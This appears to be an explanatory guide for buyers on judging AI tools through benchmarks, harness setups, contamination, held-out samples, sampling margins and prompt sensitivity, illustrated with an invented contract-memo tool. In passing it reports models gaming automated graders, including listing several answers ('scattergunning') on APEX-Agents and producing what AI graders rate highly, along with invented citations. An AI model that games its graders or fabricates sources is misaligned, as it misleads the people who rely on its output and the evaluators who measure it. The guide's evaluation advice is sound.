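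A claimed improvement can be numerically correct but depend on a badly configured baseline. In November 2026 researchers reported that GPT-6 Astra had edited a tiny fraction of the internal values of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the original model had repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems, a fault that appears in its long "thinking" mode. When someone else ran the unedited model with that mode off, its default setting, it scored 44–52%. If the memo tool's seller advertises an improvement over "a standard model", the head of procurement should ask how that model was set up. A more useful comparison might be with the general-purpose assistant that the manufacturer already pays for.

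The buyer should also ask whether a person or a program did the grading. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. If he is right, an automated grader's score could overstate that model's usefulness more than that of other models.

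### How the setup changes a score

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. The same model scored 70.3% on the test's standard setup, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes from ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goal the player has to discover, so a model's score depends heavily on what it can remember from one move to the next.

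ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of the model in two setups, each at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize describes both setups in its report on the model's predecessor. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories into summaries.

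| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, cost $26,098 | 98.6%, cost $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, cost $40,705 | 99.9%, cost $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, cost $38,166 | 98.0%, cost $21,298 |

The higher-scoring runs also cost less, so a larger budget doesn't explain their scores. Changing the effort setting hardly affected the score with the adapter but moved it by 45 points with the standard harness.

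OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9% figure in its opening paragraph. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that ARC Prize published both that figure and the lower one on launch day. But a seller with room for only one number on a slide will usually choose the higher one.

OpenAI has a good argument for its preferred setup. In July 2026 two of its staff investigated why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly on these games (OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)). They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the history grew long, so the model had to keep working out each game again. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the model's score on the public games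 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, already work this way, so the company argues that tests should too.

For someone buying ChatGPT, that seems right, but the standard harness is better for comparing companies on equal terms, and the choice of harness can reverse the ranking. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Another of Mowshowitz's November 2026 posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives scores on the standard harness of 79% for Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

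The seller built a third harness for the memo tool, and neither published score applies to it. This harness may discard the model's reasoning after each document. If so, the model could read the amendment, conclude that the notice period is 90 days, and lose that conclusion before it writes the memo. The head of procurement doesn't need to understand the settings, only to ask whether the product uses the same ones as the advertised test and to get the answer in writing.

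### How a test wears out

SWE-bench Verified was for a while the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem in one of 12 public Python projects. Hidden tests check the model's code changes. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty grading. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's older models had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some of the hidden tests, for example, required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. The flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every task except these would score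 about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, and the few points left could hardly measure progress in programming.

The other reason is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The projects and the repairs people made to them are public. OpenAI used one model to question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of some original repairs or task descriptions. Gemini did so for one task from its identification number alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. In one of these, the model's reasoning included a setting that the hidden tests required but the task description didn't. The setting apparently came from the software's release notes in its training data.

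OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to any model's score. It also sells coding models, so it has an interest in which tests people use. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a review by an organisation that sells no models, labels the benchmark "Flawed" as well.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, as the replacement. Leading models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of an 80.3% score must come from broken ones. Some hidden tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass, while others rejected correct work. There is a newer version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, so buyers should check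 which version a seller is quoting.

Having an outsider run the test removes the seller's choice of setup, but it can't repair a faulty task or remove an answer the model has memorized. Willison welcomed a February 2026 update in which the SWE-bench team ran current models with the same harness, because the scores were not reported by the AI companies themselves (Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Four days later, OpenAI published its findings on the Verified subset.

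Secret tasks help more against contamination. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, explains that the organisers recognise record scores only on tasks they have not released. Even then, a company's servers receive the tasks during a test, so the organisers have to trust the company not to keep them. Epoch AI now publishes Benchmark Reviews, which Elliot Stewart announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. A buyer without technical staff can check these reviews before giving any weight to the tests on a seller's slide.

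### A founder's complaint from 2025

Some buyers noticed a mismatch between scores and results well before these audits. In March 2025, Dean Valentine, the founder of a company that uses AI to find security flaws in software, wrote in *On Recent AI Model Progress* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had greatly improved his product in 2024 but that almost nothing released since had made a difference. He had tried nearly every major new model on his company's own tests. Founders in other industries told him that they had also seen new models with good benchmark results perform only modestly in their own evaluations.

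Valentine considered several explanations. He suspected that AI companies were partly cheating by training on test answers. He also thought that most benchmarks resembled school exams made up of short, self-contained puzzles, whereas his product had to navigate a large codebase and work out what its owners were trying to protect. The models also tended to report harmless code as a "potential" problem, even after he had explained that his overworked customers wanted to hear only about serious problems. He admitted that the fault could lie in his own product's design. His evidence, which came from one company's tests and some conversations, was not enough to show which explanation was right.

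Valentine's conclusion that models had barely become more useful is now out of date. In his field, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Willison, up from 78.5% and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported these scores itself, and Valentine distrusted that kind of evidence, so they might not have persuaded him. The more than eightfold rise on the Remote Labor Index in the year to October 2026 is harder to dismiss, because people grade the work and most of the projects are private.

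The later discovery of contamination in SWE-bench Verified doesn't prove his suspicion of cheating either. OpenAI examined newer models than the ones he had tried, and models can learn public answers without anyone intending it. His practice of running every new model on the same internal tests has held up better. From the results, he could tell when a release was worth adopting in 2024 and when it wasn't in early 2025, and he would have been able to see when that changed.

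### What a demonstration is for

A seller can fairly answer a complaint about hand-picked examples by saying that a demonstration is supposed to show what is possible. If a manager doubts that software can read a 60-page contract and find the notice clause, one good memo shows that it can. Nobody can review dozens of memos in an hour, and a failure during the demonstration may come from a missing file or a poor connection rather than the tool. The seller also can't show how the product will perform with the buyer's records before connecting it to them.

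The reply holds as long as the seller claims only that the tool can do the task. It doesn't justify using the same ten memos to predict how many analysts the manufacturer will need next year, because that number depends on the acceptance rate.

Buyers also contribute to the problem when they expect a flawless demonstration. Suppose two sellers offer the same tool, with its 78.5% acceptance rate. One draws ten contracts at random and shows all ten memos, of which about two, on average, will be unacceptable. The other picks ten routine contracts and has a 60% chance that all ten memos will be acceptable. A buyer who prefers the cleaner demonstration will usually choose the seller who told them less. Buyers would do better to ask both sellers for a memo that went wrong and an explanation of how they found the fault, because a seller who can't produce one may never have checked.

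The head of procurement can also bring the Northmere contract to the meeting, along with an analyst who knows the right notice date. One contract is too few to measure the acceptance rate, but the result will show everyone how the tool handles an amendment.

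## Choosing test tasks from the buyer's own work

To estimate an acceptance rate for several hundred contracts, the head of procurement needs a sample of the manufacturer's own renewals, drawn before anyone knows which ones the tool does well. There are five steps:

1. List every contract that came up for renewal in the past year.
2. Group the contracts by type and by what an error would cost.
3. Draw contracts at random within each group.
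4. Copy each contract's files as they stood when the analyst started work, including duplicates and badly named scans.
5. Keep part of the sample away from anyone who sets up or tunes the tool.

The list should come from a system that records every contract, such as the purchase ledger. An archive of finished memos leaves out contracts that renewed automatically because nobody wrote a memo in time, and those are probably the awkward ones. Asking analysts for examples also skews the sample, since people remember disasters. In Epoch AI's first test on its own work, Anson Ho deliberately chose three tasks he expected to be hard for AI. That is a good way to find a tool's weaknesses, but it can't be used to estimate an acceptance rate.

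A few groups are enough. The manufacturer could separate routine contracts from exceptions and put the largest contracts in a third group, because a wrong notice date costs far more on a €2 million contract than on one for window cleaning. If there are only a dozen very large contracts, the analysts can test them all. With too many groups, each one becomes too small to measure. *SQBench* divides its 60 business tasks into 12 combinations of industry and task type, with five tasks in each, and warns that differences between them don't show which kind of work is harder in general. In a group of five, one extra failure lowers a model's pass rate by 20 percentage points.

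### How many memos to review

In the invented workload described earlier, 70% of contracts are routine, with an acceptance rate of 95%, and 30% are exceptions, with a rate of 40%. The overall acceptance rate is therefore 78.5%. If the analysts review a simple random sample of *n* memos, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the overall acceptance rate. For 100 memos, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.785 × 0.215/100), or about eight percentage points either way.

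The buyer learns more from the same 100 reviews if the analysts split them evenly between the two groups. The analysts then calculate a rate for each group and weight the two rates by the groups' shares of the real workload. The margin of error becomes 1.96 × √(0.7² × 0.95 × 0.05/50 + 0.3² × 0.40 × 0.60/50), or about six percentage points.

| How the analysts choose 100 memos | Margin for the overall rate | Margin for the exceptions |
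|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | ±8 points | About ±18 points |
| 70 routine, 30 exceptions | ±6 points | ±18 points |
| 50 routine, 50 exceptions, reweighted | ±6 points | ±14 points |

Most of the gain in the overall figure comes from fixing the number of exceptions in advance, since a simple random sample could easily contain anywhere from 21 to 39 of them. The even split also gives the most precise estimate for the weak group, although a 40% rate would be clearly unacceptable even with the wider margin. The 50/50 sample needs reweighting, because simply counting its acceptable memos would give an overall rate of about 67.5%, which is 11 points too low.

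The simple formula works badly when nearly everything passes. If 48 of the 50 routine memos are acceptable, its range goes above 100%. The Wilson interval, which most statistics programs offer, gives 87% to 99%.

Analysts have to review four times as many memos to halve the margin of error. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark*, built a test from data at the software company Atlassian and found that results became stable at about 600 samples per task type. Many of their tasks were short questions that software could score, whereas the memos need an analyst's review. If we assume a plausible half an hour per memo, 600 reviews would take 300 hours and 100 would take 50.

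A buyer comparing two tools should have both draft memos for the same contracts. Only the contracts where one tool passes and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose there are 18 such contracts, and the first tool passes on 14 of them. If the tools were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) used this method, called McNemar's test, and found no significant difference between its two leading models, which scored 24.0% and 23.0%, even with 480 tasks.

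### Why tidy files flatter a tool

A folder with only the contract, its amendment and the spending records already contains some of the analyst's work, because somebody has decided which documents matter. Suppose the memo tool finds every relevant document for 85% of contracts and, once it has them, writes an acceptable memo 92% of the time. If it always fails without them, a test on tidy folders will show a rate of 92%, but on real folders the rate will be about 78%. (These numbers are invented too.)

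*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found that giving models more context about a task improved their results. Whoever prepares the test can therefore raise the score without changing the model. The Remote Labor Index, like GDPval, supplies only the information needed for each task. Brand and Burnham point out that this distorts the Remote Labor Index less, because a freelancer usually starts with a brief and a few files.

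To build the APEX-Agents benchmark, teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent 5–10 days acting out a client project, with one member playing the client. They sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides. The projects produced 33 collections of files, with an average of 166 files each. Experts then wrote tasks that a model can complete only by finding the right files, such as calculating a ratio from the share price in a financial model and the earnings in a separate set of accounts. The collections also contain duplicates and half-finished work for other projects.

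In February 2026, the top score was 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval, but the irrelevant files don't explain the whole difference. Models have no web access on APEX-Agents, and they pass a task only if they meet every criterion. The experts also tested their tasks on leading models and revised them to be harder, so the tasks may be less typical of office work.

A September 2026 revision of APEX-Agents, described in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct evidence. Experts put details that determine the right answer into emails, spreadsheets and other documents, and the instructions told the models that such details might be there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the communications in 93.1% of its runs, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. When Kimi K3 did search, its pass rate on a task was 29.7% higher. Those runs may also have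 been more thorough in other ways, so the search may not explain the whole increase. Even so, a test on tidy folders would not have revealed how often each model searches.

The best models now handle this kind of clutter well. The *APEX newsletter* from Mercor, which runs the benchmark, listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% in October 2026, with a margin of 4.3 points. The best score in January was 24.0%. Better models explain only part of the rise, because the two figures come from different versions of the benchmark, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that clearer tasks raised scores. Brand and Burnham also say they can't tell how realistic the constructed clutter is, a doubt that buyers can avoid by copying real folders.

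The manufacturer could reasonably tidy its files before it starts using the tool. To test whether that would be worthwhile, the analysts can run a few dozen contracts twice, once with the existing folders and once with tidied ones. If the acceptance rate is much higher with the tidied folders, the manufacturer can compare that improvement with the cost of the clean-up.

The buyer does need to remove everything dated after the analyst began work. An old contract folder may contain the analyst's finished memo or the notice letter that followed, and the tool could copy the recommendation from either. Brand and Burnham found a related flaw in about 5% of GDPval tasks, because those tasks ask for work from a point of view that is now in the past. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

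### Benchmarks that come closer to a workplace

*EnterpriseClawBench* draws its tasks from real requests that employees of an AI startup made to an internal agent between March and May 2026. It keeps 852 of the 5,291 possible tasks recovered, or about 16%. It leaves out tasks for reasons such as missing files or dependence on the network, keeps only self-contained requests, and rewrites each conversation as a single prompt. These steps make the tests repeatable, but they remove some of the confusion that made the sessions realistic. A buyer will also have to drop some contracts, and should count them. If the analysts can rebuild the files for only half the contracts in the sample, the acceptance rate applies only to contracts like the ones they rebuilt.

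On 120 human-audited tasks, the best combination, GPT-5.5 with the Codex harness, had an average quality score of 0.663 out of 1, which is not an acceptance rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the models that had trouble with the Hermes harness, scoring 0.458 with it and 0.62 to 0.64 with three others. The absolute scores are out of date because there are stronger models now, but a buyer should still run the test tasks through the actual product, since the harness can affect the results. Finance and marketing tasks were among the hardest, possibly because they depend on each company's own conventions. A public benchmark can't test whether a tool follows this manufacturer's convention of always counting notice periods in calendar days.

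*SQBench* has a stricter standard, though its 220 tasks use anonymised or made-up materials. To get a strict pass, a deliverable must meet every functional requirement and avoid all ten risks on a list that includes fabricating facts, taking unauthorised actions and claiming the work is finished before it is. In July 2026 the best of 27 model configurations, Kimi K3, scored a weighted average of 60.5% across all tasks. The configurations averaged 53.1% on general office workflows but only 18.5% on business scenarios in finance, industry, healthcare and public administration.

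In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a market-research report that met every functional requirement, but some of its source links could not be verified or looked invented. The report scored 1.00 for completion but failed after the penalty reduced its score to 0.20. This rule would also catch the invented clause 14.6 in the Northmere memo.

But not every listed risk should disqualify a result. Of 2,348 results that met all the functional requirements, 113 failed because of a risk, and 92 of those involved inefficient behaviour such as repeated failed attempts. A manager who receives a correct memo doesn't care whether the tool opened the contract three times. The head of procurement can also set disqualifying faults, but should choose them with the people who use the memos.

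### When the right output is a question

Some contract files don't contain enough information for a recommendation. An analyst given such a file would ask a colleague or refuse to guess. A test in which every task has an answer can't show whether the tool would do the same. The table gives four invented cases.

| What the file contains | Right output |
|---|---|
| A contract that refers to an amendment, but no amendment | A request for the missing document |
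| Two undated amendments, with notice periods of 60 and 90 days | A question that points out the conflict |
| No signed contract, only a quotation | A refusal to recommend renewal terms |
| An amendment attached to an old email | A memo with the right date and no question |

The last case is needed because a tool that asks a question about every contract would do perfectly on the other three and still be useless. For the first two cases, the testers should prepare an answer to the expected question, give every tool that same answer, and grade the resulting memo. *SQBench* deducts 0.6 from the score when an agent is overconfident and fails to ask for help or hand the task over.

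A tool may also give several answers instead of choosing one. In July 2026, Bennett and colleagues found that models were raising their APEX-Agents scores this way, which they call scattergunning. The automated grader checked only whether the right answer appeared, so a model could gain by listing two or three. A memo that gives the notice date as "31 December or 30 January, depending on the document" contains the right date, but the manager still has to read the contract. The revised benchmark gives no credit for such answers and warns the models about this. For each test contract, the analysts should write down beforehand whether the file is enough to determine the date. If it is, the memo must give only one.

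A random sample may contain only two or three files like these, so the analysts will probably need to construct more. They should report results for the constructed cases separately, because adding them to the random sample would distort the overall acceptance rate.

### Keeping some tasks back

The seller needs examples of real contracts to set the tool up properly, and a test without that preparation would be unfair. The head of procurement could draw 140 contracts, 70 from each group, and give the seller a random 20 from each group. The other 100 are held-out tasks, which neither the seller nor the manufacturer's own prompt writers should see before the test.

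Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* compares scores on public tests with scores on versions extended with new tasks. One of the tests, BrowseComp, asks models to find obscure information on the internet.

| Model | Public BrowseComp | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.8% | 48.2% |
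| GPT-6 Luna | 83.3% | 47.2% |

The drops alone don't prove that the models had learned the public questions, because the new ones may be harder. Mercor also sells expert-built tasks, so it benefits if people distrust public tests. Still, the five models' scores fall within about six points of each other on the public version and spread across 26 points on the extended one. A buyer who looked only at the public scores would have thought the models nearly interchangeable.

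Held-out tasks lose their value with use. If the seller sees the rejected memos and adjusts the tool until it gets those contracts right, a second test on the same contracts will overstate the improvement. The buyer should then move those contracts to the setup set and draw new ones for the next test.

### Writing the standard before the test

A reviewer without a written standard can easily approve a memo because it sounds confident. The analysts and the manager should therefore agree in advance on what makes a memo acceptable. "The memo is accurate" is too vague to settle a disagreement, but two reviewers can check "the notice date follows the latest signed amendment" and get the same answer.

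Upwork's test of AI agents on 322 completed client jobs grouped its grading criteria in a helpful way. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labelled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall. For the renewal memo, the right notice date would be critical, a comparison with other suppliers optional, and an invented exit clause a pitfall. The critical list can be short. Tasks in the original APEX-Agents average about four criteria, all essential.

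The standard also has to specify how much help the tool may have. Ho's test was whether he would use the result himself, and for a newsletter article he allowed two rounds of comments. Mantell and Stewart report that in Epoch's larger test in October 2026, each model got a workspace, a Google account and about the same context as a new employee, but only one attempt and no human help. Either rule can suit a buyer if it matches how the department will use the tool. If analysts will correct every draft, "acceptable after five minutes of editing" may be a useful second measure, but it should not replace the acceptance rate.

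Even a careful standard will probably change once people start grading outputs. Shankar (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, calls this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out what those criteria should be. Some criteria seem to depend on the outputs people see, so nobody could write them all beforehand. For example, an analyst might not think to require that every cited clause exists until the tool cites a clause 14.6 that doesn't.

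This makes favouritism possible. If the tool that the head of procurement prefers keeps omitting the price clause, somebody may decide that prices were never essential. Banning all changes would prevent this, but it would also force reviewers to accept memos with faults they now know are serious. A better rule is to revise the standard using the 40 setup contracts, where changes can't affect the final result, and then freeze it before anyone opens the held-out memos.

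If a new kind of fault still turns up in the final test, the reviewers should decide how to treat it without knowing which tool produced it. They should then regrade every memo under the new rule, including those they have already accepted, and report the acceptance rates with and without the rule, so the buyer can see whether the favourite leads only because of the change.

### Grading the analysts too

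An acceptance rate of 78.5% is hard to judge without knowing how often the analysts' own memos would pass. Analysts can write memos for some of the test contracts, using the same files and without seeing the tool's versions. Reviewers then grade both sets in the same layout, with the writers' names removed. Thirty analyst memos would give only a rough figure, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points if the analysts' rate is 85%, but that is enough to show whether the standard is realistic. If the reviewers reject half of the analysts' memos, either the standard is stricter than the department's normal practice or the instructions are unclear.

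*SQBench* has no human baseline, so its 18.5% average on business scenarios could reflect weak models, unusually hard tasks or harsh rules. For APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues asked experts who had not worked on the tasks to do 96 of them from scratch. This exposed minor problems with the prompt, the rubric or other task details in 10% of cases, and they then fixed those problems across the rest of the benchmark. A buyer should expect similar errors in its own test tasks, and without a human baseline it can't tell an analyst's mistake in the answer key from a mistake by the tool.

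The exercise also showed that experts had overestimated how long these tasks would take. They had guessed 1.70 hours on average, but the tasks took 1.37. A buyer who calculates savings from the analysts' guesses could make the same error, so the baseline memos are worth timing.

Old memos are easier to obtain, but the versions on file usually include the manager's corrections. The tool's memos are uncorrected, so a fair comparison requires the analysts' first drafts.

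## Varying the prompts and repeating the runs

Each of the 100 held-out contracts needs a prompt. A test that uses only wording the seller has found to work will tend to overstate the quality of the results the analysts get when they write their own prompts.

Requests can differ in two ways, as these invented examples show.

| Request | How it differs from the seller's |
|---|---|
| "Draft a one-page renewal memo for Northmere, using the contract and all its amendments." | This is the seller's wording |
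| "Please write one page on whether to renew Northmere. Go by the contract and every amendment." | Same meaning in other words |
| "Should we renew Northmere?" | Leaves out the length, the format and the documents to use |

If the tool fails only when someone rephrases the full request, it is sensitive to wording, but if it fails on "Should we renew Northmere?", it may just lack instructions. The buyer should test for these problems separately, because analysts can learn to supply missing information but can't be expected to guess which wording will work.

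### Access@k and Reliable@k

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measure each task's success rate across wordings that mean the same thing. If *A* is that rate and someone draws *k* wordings at random, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *A*)ᵏ and the chance that all succeed is *A*ᵏ. Averaging over tasks, written E, gives the formulas for the two measures:

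- Access@k = E[1 − (1 − *A*)ᵏ], the chance that at least one wording succeeds
- Reliable@k = E[*A*ᵏ], the chance that every wording succeeds

Suppose two tools both succeed 50% of the time on a set of contracts. One always succeeds on the same half and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 50% chance on every contract, depending on how the prompt is worded.

| Wordings tried | Steady tool, Access and Reliable | Erratic tool, Access | Erratic tool, Reliable |
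|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 97% | 3% |

A seller who tries five wordings per contract before a meeting can make the erratic tool look almost perfect, but the steady tool would still fail on half the contracts.

If each contract gets one request from one analyst, both tools will produce the same number of acceptable memos. But the steady tool's failures are easier to manage. If it always fails on contracts with amendments, for example, the department can give those to an analyst and rely on the tool for the others. With the erratic tool, someone has to check every memo. Faghih and colleagues recommend Access@k where a failure is easy to detect and retry, and Reliable@k where a failure may go unnoticed, as a wrong notice date easily can.

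Real models also differ in this way. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average success. In 53% of the pairs, one model scored higher on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. On a test of tool use, for example, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 9.6 points higher than Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, on Reliable@5 but 6.8 points lower on Access@5.

### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

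In an early study from 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that superficial formatting choices could change a score by up to 76 points, according to *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026). A large 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues also found significant differences in accuracy between versions of the same prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test unrelated to the ARC-AGI games, labelling the options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four models.

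Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that the scoring caused much of this variation between prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Multiple-choice questions are usually scored by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers, without using its written reply. Those probabilities can change with the format even if the model would give the right answer in its own words. With this method, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 0.28, but fell to 0.005 when another language model judged the meaning of the replies. Automated graders can be sensitive to their own prompts too, but here their judgments closely matched those of human markers.

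Janeiro and colleagues confirmed the scoring problem using a different method. Without changing the model, they replaced only the correct option with a paraphrase to which the model assigned a higher probability. This raised their smallest model's accuracy by about eight points, and they found similar effects in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

The human marking also gives evidence of real sensitivity to the template. People marked a model's answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, all 12 answers got the same verdict, so on the other 27% the choice of template changed whether the answer was right. The average score can still stay nearly constant, because the answers a template makes wrong can be offset by others it makes right.

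Changing the prompt had almost no effect in a test of stronger models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with three different prompts. One asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert and follow a set method, and the last allowed only a single letter in reply. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Even if it missed different questions each time, it answered at least 96% of them correctly under all three prompts.

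Scores this close to 100% leave little room for prompts to matter. But the two weakest models, which scored between 56% and 64%, also varied by less than two points, so high scores can't be the only reason the averages were stable. In Ku's smaller test of 77 questions, one of the weak models went from 53% to 70% when the prompt changed, but the effect disappeared on the larger set, which shows how easily chance can look like prompt sensitivity.

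Faghih and colleagues compared rewording a question with repeating it. They gave four models about 400 short factual and mathematical questions, each in seven wordings, and collected five answers per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings of a question were more likely to be one right and one wrong than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of its questions right, which left little room for correctness to vary.

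| | Models | What changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Seven, all small or low-cost | Instructions and answer format | Average accuracy is stable with a better grader |
| Ku | Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 | Instructions around an unchanged question | Averages hardly change |
| Faghih and colleagues | Four, including GPT-4o | The question itself | Rewording changes correctness more than asking again |

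These findings are compatible, because a model's average score can stay almost the same across wordings while the questions it gets right change. Such changes become rare when a model succeeds nearly every time, as GPT-5 did on the law school test. The rewording experiment used older or smaller models, so its percentages are probably too high for the best current models.

### From short answers to memos

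None of the three studies tested long deliverables, but each has implications for them. An analyst who reviews a memo will accept "31 December" and "31/12" as the same date, so a careful output review should mostly avoid the scoring fault that Hua and colleagues found. Ku's result suggests that wording will matter little on routine contracts, where the invented memo tool already succeeds 95% of the time. It is less reassuring about the exceptions, where the acceptance rate is 40%. Faghih and colleagues' findings suggest that two analysts with different habits could have the same acceptance rate but get bad memos on different contracts.

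A memo also has more places where rewording the request can cause errors. Suppose that rewording changes the result on each of ten essential requirements only 1% of the time. If the changes are independent, about 10% of memos will still differ on at least one requirement. But the contract file stays the same however the request is worded, and a good tool should take the notice date from the file. Short-answer tests can't show which effect is stronger. Princeton's comment to NIST reported that agents often fail after a rewording, which is one reason to expect some sensitivity in longer work.

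*Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) tested whether small models that run on a desktop computer could find 40 rule violations. Given a free-form request, one model repeated a single finding 358 times over 37 minutes and scored 4 out of 40. With a checklist, it finished in under three minutes and scored 19. But another model broke down when given the more structured prompt, so buyers can't assume that a checklist always helps. Leading models may be less fragile, and a checklist changes more than the prompt's wording.

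Tuning a model for one prompt can make it more dependent on that prompt. *Augur* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned for a product that predicts reactions to business decisions. The model got 8 of 11 cases right with the product's own prompt but none with a generic prompt, largely because it gave verdicts outside the five that the product accepts. A person might have understood some of those answers, so the zero score is partly the scoring problem again. But when another program reads the verdict, an answer in the wrong format is a real failure.

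### Picking the best prompt

Trying several prompts and keeping the best is a sensible way to set up a tool, but the best prompt's score will usually overstate its true acceptance rate. Suppose the seller writes ten equally good prompts, each with a true acceptance rate of 70%, and tries each on 20 contracts. Some will score above 70% by luck, and if their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 85% on average. When the analysts use that prompt on new contracts, its rate will fall back to about 70%.

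More practice contracts make the bias smaller.

| Practice contracts per prompt | Average score of the best of ten prompts | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85% | 70% |
| 50 | 80% | 70% |
| 100 | 77% | 70% |

In practice, the prompts' errors are not independent, because the seller tries them all on the same contracts and most prompts fail on the hard ones. If all ten fail on the same six contracts out of 20, they all score 70% and there is no bias. The real figure will normally be between 70% and 85%, but the buyer can't tell where without the results for every prompt.

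Each combination of model, effort setting and way of searching the file that the seller tries is also another chance to get a lucky score. The seller should still pick the highest score, because if some prompts really are better than others, this will tend to find one of them. But the buyer needs the winner's score on contracts that weren't used to choose it.

### When the request leaves something out

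Analysts often won't give the tool everything in one message. They may ask for a memo, then mention that the plant might close next year, and then remember an amendment in someone's email. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affected 15 models. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had another model, acting as the user, reveal at most one piece per message. Scores were on average 39% lower than when the model got the complete instruction at the start.

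In a control test, the models received all the pieces in one message, as a list. This changed the wording, but the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so most of the loss came from receiving the information gradually. The table gives GPT-4o's average scores on programming, database, maths and tool-use tasks.

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 93.0 |
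| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, repeating the earlier ones each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 |

Repeating everything at the end helped, but the score was still 14 points lower than when the list was given in one message. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own wrong drafts. For the memo tool, this suggests that an analyst who discovers a missing amendment should start a new conversation with the whole request rather than add a correction to the old one.

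The experiment is artificial, since few people reveal a task in five small steps, but GPT-4o and its smaller version also became less reliable when the instructions came in only two pieces. In the conference version of the study, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain that the scoring favored conversations in which the instructions came in pieces. Each conversation got the score of its best answer, so a model had several attempts in those conversations and only one when the instructions came together.

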